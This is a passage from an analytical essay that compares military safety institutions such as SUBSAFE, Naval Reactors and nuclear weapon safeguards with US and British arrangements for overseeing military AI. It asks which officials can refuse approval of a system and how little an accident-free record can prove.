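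Their other complaint was about the word "reliability". A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system made of reliable parts can still cause unacceptable losses, which makes it unsafe. When Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, unfolded its legs above Mars in 1999, the movement produced a brief signal, as engineers knew it would. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed, although the legs and the software had both worked as specified. An organisation could lose a machine in the same way even if everyone in it did their own job perfectly.

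Soule, who worked in Navy nuclear maintenance, points out in *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe* that the original studies also left out the carriers' propulsion plants. The researchers sailed on two nuclear-powered ships but did not study the organisation that ran their reactors. Naval Reactors shares the preoccupation with failure, but it also requires operators to follow written procedures word for word, unlike the officers who negotiated the next day's flights. The five habits can't fully explain the safety of Navy reactors, and people who cite that record as proof of the theory are relying on an organisation the studies didn't cover.

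### Nuclear weapons: always and never

American weapons designers sum up their task as "always/never". A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and must never explode otherwise, whether through accident, theft or a crew member's madness. These demands for reliability and safety conflict, because a lock that stops a rogue officer can also stop a loyal one who hasn't received the code.

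The physics of a nuclear warhead helps prevent an accidental nuclear explosion. A warhead contains conventional explosive around a nuclear core, and detonators must set off the explosive in a precise pattern to squeeze the core evenly. A fire or a bullet would normally set it off at only one point. A US standard from 1968 requires that, if this happens, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT be no more than one in a million.

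Stray electricity could also fire the detonators just as a deliberate signal would. Since the late 1970s, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, have put the firing circuits of new designs behind a barrier that keeps electricity out. Power can enter only through switches called strong links. One closes after it receives a long, unusual pattern of pulses, which a person has to send and lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. Another closes after the weapon senses the conditions of a real attack, such as the acceleration of a missile. The barrier also encloses a weak link, a component that the firing circuit needs and that fails easily in heat. In a fire, it should fail and disable the weapon before the strong links stop working.

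The remaining safeguards concern people. Many weapons have coded locks, which the United States began fitting in the 1960s, starting with weapons based in Europe. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each of the two must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Civilian laboratories design the warheads for what is now the National Nuclear Security Administration, while the armed forces store and would use them. Each service involved also has a safety study group, with members from the military and civilian sides. The group studies a weapon together with its aircraft or missile before the weapon enters service, repeats the study later, and proposes the rules that crews must follow.

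The Air Force doesn't pay or promote Sandia's civilian engineers, so they have a good deal of independence, but they have no veto. In 1974 Sandia warned that older bombs carried by aircraft needed to be retired or fitted with modern safety devices, but the services kept some of them for well over a decade. Sandia could only keep arguing, unlike a Navy engineer who can refuse a waiver.

### Close calls in the archives

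No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that there is also no known case of an accidental war, although accidents have often raised tensions between countries. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used declassified military records and interviews to test whether good organisation explains this safety record. He found many more dangerous incidents than the public record had suggested.

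Several close calls with nuclear weapons happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so they had reason to think war had begun. An officer learned of the mistake and drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

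Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba to Florida. Somebody had been running a test tape of a simulated attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. Other radars that should have been able to check the report were not working, and officers learned that it was false when no explosion followed.

Sagan also found a case in which a safeguard created a new danger. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that commanders could tell a broken communications line from a Soviet attack. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the aircraft had hit the radar and a bomb had detonated, commanders would have lost contact with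 both the radar and the bomber and received a report of a nuclear blast. They could easily have mistaken this for a Soviet attack.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better than the Berkeley theory did. He also thought that organisations learned poorly from close calls, because commanders had reasons to hide embarrassing incidents or blame individuals for them. Leveson and colleagues object that the same incidents could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked. This is a fair objection to the collection as a whole, but it is less convincing for individual incidents when we look at what stopped each one. At Thule, the bombs behaved as their designers intended when the explosive burned and went off. At Volk Field, the fighters stopped because a man reached the runway in a car, which no safety study had planned, and near misses of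 that kind are evidence of luck.

Sagan's findings still don't establish Perrow's strongest claim. A miswired alarm is an ordinary fault that an electrician could have found by testing the alarm. And after 1968 the Air Force removed the danger of another accident like the one at Thule by ending its routine airborne alert flights with nuclear weapons.

### The Damascus explosion and the Minot flight

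In September 1980 an airman working in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket from a wrench. It fell roughly 80 feet, bounced and punctured the fuel tank of a Titan II missile, which carried a nine-megaton warhead. Fuel poured into the silo. As the tank lost pressure, the crew feared that it would collapse and that the fuel would mix with the oxidiser stored above it, since the two ignite on contact. Senior officers far away debated for hours what to do. After two airmen went in to take readings, the missile exploded, killing one of them, injuring 21 other people and throwing the warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not detonate or leak plutonium.

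Damascus fits the idea of tight coupling well, because one dropped tool started a chain of events that nobody could interrupt. It fits Perrow's idea of an unforeseeable accident poorly, because people drop tools, and it is easy to foresee that a heavy one might pierce a thin tank full of rocket fuel. Supporters of the Berkeley theory can point out that distant commanders made decisions that people on the spot understood better. But the most important fact for nuclear safety is that the warhead survived, even though it was an older type without modern electrical safeguards. This is some evidence that the "never" side of the design works, though a single explosion tests only one way a weapon can fail.

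The Minot incident was less dramatic but in a way worse for the organisation, because for about 36 hours nobody knew that six nuclear warheads were missing. On 29 August 2007 crews at Minot Air Force Base, North Dakota, loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The missiles were due for retirement and should have carried dummy warheads, but six had nuclear ones. The bomber sat overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, flew to Louisiana the next day, and stood there for hours before anyone noticed the mistake.

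At least four groups of people should have caught the mistake: those who took the missiles from storage, those who towed them, those who loaded them, and the aircrew. The navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which happened to be the ones carrying dummy warheads. Suppose each group would miss a real warhead once in 100 times. If the checks are independent, all four groups will miss it once in 100 million times. But if each group assumes that the previous one has looked, the chance that all four miss it is much closer to one in 100. Perrow and Sagan had both warned about backups that encourage people to relax, and Minot is strong evidence for that warning.

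However, Minot is poor evidence that such failures are inevitable. The system was not especially complex, nobody had to hurry, and a proper check of the warheads would have caught the error. The Air Force's investigators found that crews at the base had gradually stopped following the handling rules. The safeguards against detonation stayed in place throughout, so the Air Force lost custody of the warheads but did not come close to an explosion.

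This gradual slide suggests how the two theories might fit together. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises work by Shrivastava and colleagues, who thought that both camps had neglected time. A well-run organisation has few accidents while its good habits last. After a long safe period, people are tempted to take shortcuts, a process the sociologist Scott Snook called "practical drift". The shortcuts do little harm until something unusual requires everyone to follow the procedures exactly. On this view, the Berkeley researchers studied organisations before the drift had gone far, and Perrow explained what can happen afterwards.

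This explanation is plausible, and SUBSAFE's reviewers found something similar in the 1980s. But it can also make the Berkeley theory impossible to disprove. In 2001 the submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced into a Japanese training ship, killing nine people. An article in APSF (2003), a newsletter on safety in anaesthesia, said that the submarine had gone from high reliability to low "in a matter of hours". If an organisation is said to stop being highly reliable shortly before each of its accidents, then highly reliable organisations never have accidents, by definition. To avoid this circularity, researchers would have to measure the drift before an accident and predict which organisations were at risk.

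### What a record without accidents can prove

Suppose a reactor has the same chance, p, of an accident in every year of operation. The chance of n reactor-years without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). Statisticians usually rule out values of p that would have made an accident-free record less than 5 per cent likely. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3. With no accidents in n reactor-years, the 95 per cent upper bound on the annual accident rate is therefore about 3/n.

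*Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2019 War on the Rocks article by two naval officers, credits American naval vessels with over 6,200 reactor-years without a radiological incident. With no incidents in that time, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about three divided by 6,200, or 0.0005 a year for each reactor. For a fleet with 100 reactors, the record is therefore compatible with anything from almost no risk to one incident about every 20 years.

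Newer figures barely change this. If the Navy has run about 100 reactors since 2019, it had reached roughly 6,900 reactor-years by 2026, which moves the bound to one accident in 23 years. The latest official total is given in miles and was over 179 million by July 2026, so the same rule gives at most one accident per 60 million miles. The fleet has averaged a little under 3 million miles a year since 1982, which makes that bound about one accident in 20 years.

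These are upper bounds. The true rate may be far lower, but nobody can tell from the record how much lower. If the rate were one accident in 1,000 reactor-years, the Navy would have had only a 0.2 per cent chance of completing 6,200 reactor-years without an accident, so the record is strong evidence against a rate that high. At one in 10,000 the chance would be 54 per cent, and at one in 100,000 it would be 94 per cent. A clean record is only 1.7 times as likely at the lower of these two rates, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them, although the difference would matter a great deal to people who live near a naval port.

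The Navy's 6,200 reactor-years without an accident don't prove that its reactors are safer than civil ones. The world's nuclear power stations have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with three famous accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If naval reactors had accidents at the same rate, they would have about a 39 per cent chance of having none in 6,200 reactor-years. There are other good reasons to think that the Navy does better, including its inspections and the evidence its engineers collect.

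The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. A fleet's current accident rate will be below its historical average if the fleet has grown safer, and above it if its habits have slipped. A long record is therefore better evidence about past crews than about current ones.

### Submarine losses before and after 1963

Before SUBSAFE, the US Navy lost a submarine outside combat every three years on average. At that rate, it would have lost 21 in the 63 years since 1963, but it lost only one at sea, *Scorpion*. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, so submarines clearly became safer, though it is much harder to say whether SUBSAFE was the reason.

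Counting only from the end of the Second World War is fairer, and gives three losses in the 18 years up to and including *Thresher*, then one in the 63 years since. If SUBSAFE had made no difference and the four losses had fallen at random over the 81 years, the chance of at least three falling in the first 18 would be about 4 per cent. The record therefore still looks like good evidence for the programme.

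But the Navy began SUBSAFE because *Thresher* sank, so the "before" period was bound to include that loss, and counting it exaggerates the contrast. Without *Thresher* there are two losses before and one after. The same calculation then gives about 13 per cent, so an improvement of that size could easily be luck.

SUBSAFE's rules on seawater pipes and records would probably not have saved two of the submarines lost before it began. *Cochino* sank in 1949 after explosions and fires in its batteries, and *Stickleback* sank in 1958 after a destroyer escort rammed it during an exercise. Both were diesel-electric submarines, which had to spend much of their time at or near the surface, where they could collide with other ships. Nuclear submarines can stay deep for weeks, and the fleet is smaller than it was in the 1950s. These changes in ships and missions would have altered the number of losses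 even without SUBSAFE.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a loss. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to USS *Miami* while it was in dock. Nobody died and the submarine didn't sink, but the Navy scrapped it because repairs would have cost too much.

The better argument for SUBSAFE is based on how accidents happen. A programme that finds and fixes faults like *Thresher*'s weak joints and freezing valves removes known ways for a submarine to sink. That is a good reason to believe SUBSAFE works, although we can't measure how well from the number of submarines lost.

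### Choosing cases and finding controls

Roberts acknowledges that most research on high reliability still begins by choosing organisations that seem reliable. Clare's study of successful programme leaders has the same weakness. If unreliable organisations also train constantly and let junior staff raise the alarm, those habits can't explain the difference in reliability, and researchers who study only organisations that seem reliable won't find this out. Roberts also points out that the researchers studied only parts of organisations. A flight deck is one part of a carrier, and good practice there is little evidence of good navigation, as the grounding of *Enterprise* suggests. Roberts finds it disconcerting that "high reliability organisation" has since become a marketing label.

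A better study would measure the habits of many similar units, then record which units later had more accidents. Aircraft squadrons would suit this, because there are many of them and they have enough minor accidents to count. A navy could also introduce a new kind of training on some ships a year before others, choosing the order at random. It could not ethically test certification by leaving half of its submarines uncertified.

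Counting small errors instead of disasters would give researchers far more data. A million settings of the cable machinery on *Enterprise* without an error that led to the loss of an aircraft would put the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of such errors at about three per million settings, a much tighter bound than any count of lost ships could provide. Reports of near misses are harder to use, because they may double when a squadron becomes more dangerous or when its pilots become more honest. If a commander rewards low numbers, pilots will soon report fewer near misses, whether or not the squadron has become safer.

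Engineers cannot learn from accidents alone whether nuclear weapons are safe enough. The Pentagon's official list has 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, and none led to a nuclear explosion. If each had been an equally good test, the upper bound on the chance of a nuclear explosion would be about 9 per cent per accident. The US standard is one in a million. Confirming it would take far more accidents than anyone could accept, so engineers have to test components with fire, crushing and electric shocks, then calculate the chance that all the safeguards will fail together. The result can be too low if the calculation assumes that safeguards fail independently. For example, two switches that each fail in one fire out of 1,000 meet the standard under that assumption, but the same fire heats both, which may make them more likely to fail together.

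## What militaries have set up for AI

Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE each developed around one kind of machine, but military AI is spread across hundreds of projects, from weapons that choose their own targets to chatbots that summarise email, and no single office controls it. To find out who could stop a bad system, we can ask, for each office and rule, who sets the requirements, who can refuse approval, what evidence they need, and who may grant a waiver.

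### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon first issued its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The Department of Defense's revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen.

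Suppose the US Army wants a drone that circles over a battlefield, looks for enemy radar trucks and dives on any it finds. Three officials must approve it before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. They check that the design limits where and for how long the drone can attack and accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target, and that the Army has a plan for testing it. The drone needs approval again before the Army fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. By then the Army must have completed a legal review, tested the drone in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to fool it, and shown that trained operators can understand the drone and switch it off.

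All three officials must agree each time, so any one of them can refuse. The policy official and the vice chairman don't run weapons programmes, which gives them some independence. They are unlikely to be machine learning experts, though, and they rely on a working group that includes members from the testing, legal and AI offices.

The standards the officials apply are mostly qualitative. A SUBSAFE inspector can compare the measured bond in a pipe joint with a required minimum, but the directive requires "sufficient confidence" that failures are rare and doesn't define how rare. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing them to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. The mission condition is reasonable, because a weapon could otherwise avoid hitting the wrong target by never firing, but the officials still have to decide what is acceptable.

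The directive is stricter about changes. If engineers alter the drone's algorithms, or commanders want to use it in a new place or against new targets, the Army may need both approvals again. This resembles SUBSAFE's rule that a valve must be recertified after a mechanic opens it. But a new review is necessary only if the drone differs "substantially" from the approved version, which is hard to judge after engineers retrain a model. The working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only on request.

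Several kinds of autonomous weapon don't need senior review. One is a weapon that defends a base or a crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack, if it fires at objects and not people and an operator can stop it. Patriot and Aegis qualify when they fire automatically at incoming missiles. The exemption makes sense because people can't approve each shot in time and the services have used these systems for decades. But in both of the 2003 shootings, Patriot crews faced a target that the software had classified as a missile. A new weapon of the same kind would still not need senior review, although the Army would have to test it and train its operators.

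The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The directive doesn't define urgency or set an expiry date for the waiver. The separate testing requirement still applies.

People outside the Pentagon can't easily tell whether an official has ever used the review to refuse a weapon. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) gave two possible explanations: no programme had been both autonomous and lethal enough to qualify, or any that qualified had received a waiver. A third possibility is that developers avoided designs that would trigger a review. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that an official again declined to discuss individual weapons at a briefing that January, and argued that this secrecy makes it hard to hold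 anyone to the policy. The secrecy also makes the review a weaker deterrent, because developers can't learn from any refusals the way Rickover's contractors learned from seeing him rip out bad work.

The directive also leaves out cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and anything that isn't a weapon system. A language model that helps headquarters staff plan air strikes is not itself a weapon, so it would probably fall outside the directive even if its mistakes could kill people.

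In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, says the update could radically change the American approach to autonomous weapons.

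Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine that anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true, because the revision's new chapter is about the future. But Hawley thought people were very bad at that kind of monitoring.

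### The AI office

The Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 to help the armed services adopt AI. In 2022 it combined the centre with its data and digital services offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Neither has been a technical authority. Under Directive 3000.09 the CDAO issues guidance on testing AI, monitors AI in weapons and advises the defence secretary, but nobody needs its approval to build or field a weapon.

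The CDAO also promotes "responsible AI", six tenets from a 2021 memo that cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed progress on this in October 2026. It surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction.

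Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are across all 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Six of the officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, which is partly reassuring because it shows that they had looked for risks. The answers about monitoring are more troubling, because a model can behave differently in conditions that its developers didn't test.

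The CDAO would struggle to help these projects even if they asked. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the CDAO's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation that had made the CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering.

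### The testing office and the 2025 cut

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has firmer powers than the CDAO. Congress created the post in 1983 because it didn't trust the services to judge their own weapons. The director reports to both Congress and the secretary. By law, a service needs the director's approval for its plan to operationally test a major weapon, and it can't move to full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon worked. The director can't forbid production after a bad report, but the secretary and Congress will have read it.

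Under Directive 3000.09, DOT&E also sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, decides what data the services must collect after the first round of testing, and can require new tests when software changes create new kinds of behaviour. If a weapon's software changes every few months, DOT&E has to keep deciding whether to require new tests.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader). He also ended its contractor support. Hegseth said the office had been doing redundant work that the law did not require, and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

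The order left the director's legal powers intact, and some of the work may well have been redundant. But the director still needs staff to review test plans and find what is missing. Years of cuts had weakened NASA's shuttle safety staff in much the same way. If DOT&E's 46 staff covered all 300 or more AI projects and nothing else, each person would have at least six. In practice, most AI projects are too small for DOT&E's oversight list, so the military service that wants the system evaluates it.

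Under its newest plans for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon will judge systems by how they perform. In September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a separate Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter from the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, who promised that competitions, exercises and performance in combat would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity and which it cuts. They added that nobody would declare a system ready on paper.

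This is a good way to find out whether a drone is useful, because a soldier who has struggled with one in the rain knows things that the developer doesn't. But it is a poor way to find rare and serious errors. Suppose a system meets friendly aircraft 300 times in exercises and never fires at one. By the rule for accident-free records, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the Pentagon would need about 30,000 such encounters without a mistake. If it learns the rate in combat instead, the errors could kill its own pilots.

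### The memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent senior officials and commanders a new AI strategy. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, was to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The memorandum set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

- Swarm Forge pairs elite military units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI.
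- Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.
- Ender's Foundry builds AI-enabled simulations.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons within hours.
- Project Grant is about deterrence, which it tries to make more dynamic.
- GenAI.mil gives the department's three million staff access to leading commercial models.
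- Enterprise Agents uses AI agents for office work.

Each project has a single accountable leader, much as the missile programmes of the 1950s did. The leaders report progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. Each project had six months to give its first demonstration.

The department also wants to be able to field the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A month is enough time to run a large set of automated tests, but probably too little to discover how experienced operators will misuse a new version, let alone retrain them. The memorandum requires the department to measure how quickly AI is deployed, how much people use it, how it contributes to missions and how "objective" the models are, but it doesn't require a count of accidents or serious errors.

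The memorandum requires officials to remove "blockers" in testing and certification, as well as in areas such as contracting, hiring and permission to run software on military networks. Its general instruction is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that does not come from an act of Congress.

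This power appears to cover much of what Directive 3000.09 requires, because the directive is the Pentagon's own rule. But under the directive, only the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, and the memorandum doesn't specify which procedure would prevail. The board can't waive the tests that Congress requires for major weapons, but this protection doesn't cover most AI software.

The under secretary for research and engineering now sets up the board, supervises the AI office, receives monthly reports on the speed of the main projects, and is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. Rickover, too, promoted and controlled his technology, but he stayed in his post long enough to answer for any accident. An under secretary usually leaves within a few years, and under the memorandum he is rewarded for speed.

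*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a department release reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a later memorandum on weapons for shooting down drones. Officials who refuse a request to use one must send their written reasons to a central task force. If they take longer than 30 days, the person who asked must alert the secretary's office. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memorandum soon afterwards, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Requiring reasons for a refusal is fair, and the Navy's engineers also have to defend theirs. But the announcement mentions no similar duty for approvals, so an official with a vague doubt and little time would find it easier to say yes. The Columbia Board wanted the burden of proof to fall on approval instead.

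A Pentagon software instruction that took effect in September 2026 is closer to SUBSAFE. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security, and the team must record which models and versions it used so that others can trace faults later. Developers may use only AI services with formal cybersecurity approval. These rules show that the Pentagon can ask for recorded evidence about AI when there is something definite to check, such as code, but they don't cover the advice a model gives to a commander.

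### What Congress has required

In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for programme managers, Courtney discusses the January memorandum alongside the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump had signed the previous month. The act matters because neither the secretary nor his Barrier Removal Board can waive it. It required the department to create a team to assess AI models and write common standards for them, and a steering committee to study more advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. It also called for security requirements for AI suppliers and obliged the department to tell Congress when it waives the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

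The last provision is modest but useful. The deputy secretary can still grant a waiver at any time, but now has to consider that someone outside the Pentagon may ask about it. The assessment team's influence will depend on whether a commander is allowed to use a model that has failed its assessment.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 included a provision for a robotic and autonomous systems command with its own budget and career fields. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the command would also have authority over operational testing. Its staff would know these weapons better than a general testing office does, but the organisation created to get autonomous weapons into service would also judge whether they were ready. The provision was only in the Senate's version, and in December 2026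 Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* cast doubt on whether the Pentagon's planned command had enough support in Congress.

### Model suppliers and permitted uses

For a short time, the companies that make the models had a kind of veto over how the military used them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use them in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Hegseth insisted that the contract allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth tried to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

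The government has made its position a general policy, whatever the courts decide about Anthropic. The January memorandum gave officials 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. In June the White House ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy. It also told them to ensure that no company can disable a model the armed forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval.

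The government has a strong argument. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI but not a company's board, and a commander can't plan around a tool that its maker might switch off during a battle. The rule against unapproved changes could even make AI safer, because it would let a service keep the version its crews have trained on until they are ready for the next one.

A lawful use can still be beyond what the model can do reliably, and the supplier will often know those limits best. When a shipbuilder's engineers discover that a submarine's hull is weaker than they thought, the Navy restricts how deep it may dive, and this is understood as a technical limit rather than an attempt to make strategy. Anthropic's conditions mixed moral objections with technical doubts, and a clause that allows any lawful use removes both. The Pentagon would then need its own engineers to set technical limits.

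The White House memorandum allows waivers so that agencies can keep working with a company that has fallen out of favour. Each waiver lasts at most a year, and the head of the agency must report it to the White House within 30 days. The 2023 directive sets no time limit or reporting deadline for a waiver that lets an autonomous weapon skip its senior review.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may also gain influence over military AI. Gizmodo reported in October 2026 that Trump had named him to head a "Super Intelligence Force". Directive 3000.09 gives the intelligence director no vote on weapons. Unless a new order or law changes that, Clayton could stop a military system only by persuading the president or the defense secretary.

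### Britain's JSP 936

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is a set of rules for the whole ministry and the armed forces. This one applies to AI in general, not just weapons. It turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI into duties for project teams, such as assessing ethical risks. Each major part of the ministry must name a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for whether its AI follows the rules.

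These officers belong to the organisations that want to use AI, so, like the duty holders in British military aviation, they are not independent in the Columbia Board's sense.

JSP 936 works alongside the existing safety regulators. If the Royal Air Force puts AI into an aircraft's flight controls, it must still follow the Military Aviation Authority's rules, which only the authority can waive. The operating duty holder must also sign a safety statement, backed by a safety case, before the aircraft can fly. The duty holder can therefore keep the aircraft grounded, but this power comes from the reforms after the Nimrod accident, not from the rules on AI. It is only as good as the safety case, and a duty holder may find it very hard to judge whether an impressive argument about a learned model is sound.

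No airworthiness regulator covers a model that helps headquarters staff compare plans. For that kind of AI, Britain depends much more on the senior officer's judgement and on whether the organisation listens to that officer.

### The case that slowness is dangerous

American officials think the greater danger is adopting AI too slowly. Hegseth summed this up as "Speed wins; speed dominates" in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has argued that the department used too little AI in the past, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The White House says competitors are fielding autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight.

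The argument depends on four claims:

1. AI will give a large advantage in war.
2. The side that adopts it sooner will keep much of that advantage.
3. Existing reviews mostly cause delay and seldom catch serious faults.
4. Units can find and correct the remaining faults quickly through use.

The first claim is plausible, and the second may be true for a while. Fielding models quickly may also be safer, because newer models are often more accurate. A service that spends a year testing an old model may expose its troops to mistakes that the next version would not have made.

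The claim about reviews is much weaker. Some approvals are surely pointless, as they were in Schriever's day, but the January memorandum listed testing and certification alongside hiring and contracting, without separating the checks that find faults from those that only take time. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as AI that works in operations. If he is right, cutting tests will sometimes slow the armed forces, because units will stop using a tool that has failed them.

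The memorandum sets the same pace for GenAI.mil and Agent Network, but whether units can learn from use depends on the system. If GenAI.mil puts a made-up figure in a budget summary, somebody may notice, the damage is small, and three million users will produce plenty of examples to learn from. Agent Network is meant to help with decisions about strikes. Its worst mistakes could be rare, deadly and hard to trace to the model, so the department can't learn about them in the same way.

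Critics argue that safeguards are falling behind the use of AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the June order only paid lip service to rights and privacy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the order as a decisive shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. The order does emphasise fast adoption, but it also requires testing, calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, and proposes a test range if Congress funds it.

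The critics' best evidence is that the Pentagon tried to field AI models faster than ever without first agreeing on how to test them. It set its 30-day target for new models in January 2026. In June, the White House asked for standard methods of testing national security AI and gave agencies until early October to submit them, about nine months after the Pentagon set its target. Individual programmes had their own tests, and the delay doesn't show that any particular system was unsafe. But without common methods, a senior official would find it hard to compare evidence from different programmes.

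### Which officials can really refuse

Powers of refusal are strongest when AI is part of a machine that was already dangerous without it. A British duty holder can ground an aircraft by declining to sign. Any of the three American officials in the senior review can block an autonomous weapon, unless the weapon is exempt or the deputy secretary grants a waiver. DOT&E can reject the test plan for a major weapon, and Congress has excluded this power from the Barrier Removal Board's authority.

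Officials who approve software for military networks can also refuse it, and their decisions cover ordinary AI tools as well as weapons. However, they judge whether the software is secure, but not whether its advice is good. The January memorandum also presses them to accept one another's approvals quickly, so a tool approved by one lenient office could spread across much of the department.

The offices set up specifically for AI have less power. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) can publish guidance, and its responsible AI division can explain the department's AI tenets, but the tenets are not binding, so a programme manager can ignore them without a waiver. Britain's senior officers for responsible AI have a clearer duty, but they work for the organisation whose projects they would have to stop.

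This leaves general-purpose models used for intelligence, planning and advice with the weakest checks, although these are the systems the Pentagon most wants to spread. If an analyst notices that a new version of a planning model keeps underestimating how many civilians live near a target, she can stop using it and report the problem. To stop everyone else using it, she would have to find a commander or senior official willing to act, in a department that ranks its AI projects by speed and impact.

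## Does the case for copying these designs hold for advanced AI?

If an analyst found a dangerous fault in a submarine's reactor instead of a planning model, Naval Reactors could act on it across the fleet. Several writers have proposed copying the Navy's arrangements for AI, but only a few wanted a new Rickover with the power to refuse to let AI into service. Most were looking for someone to get it there.

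### A Rickover for AI

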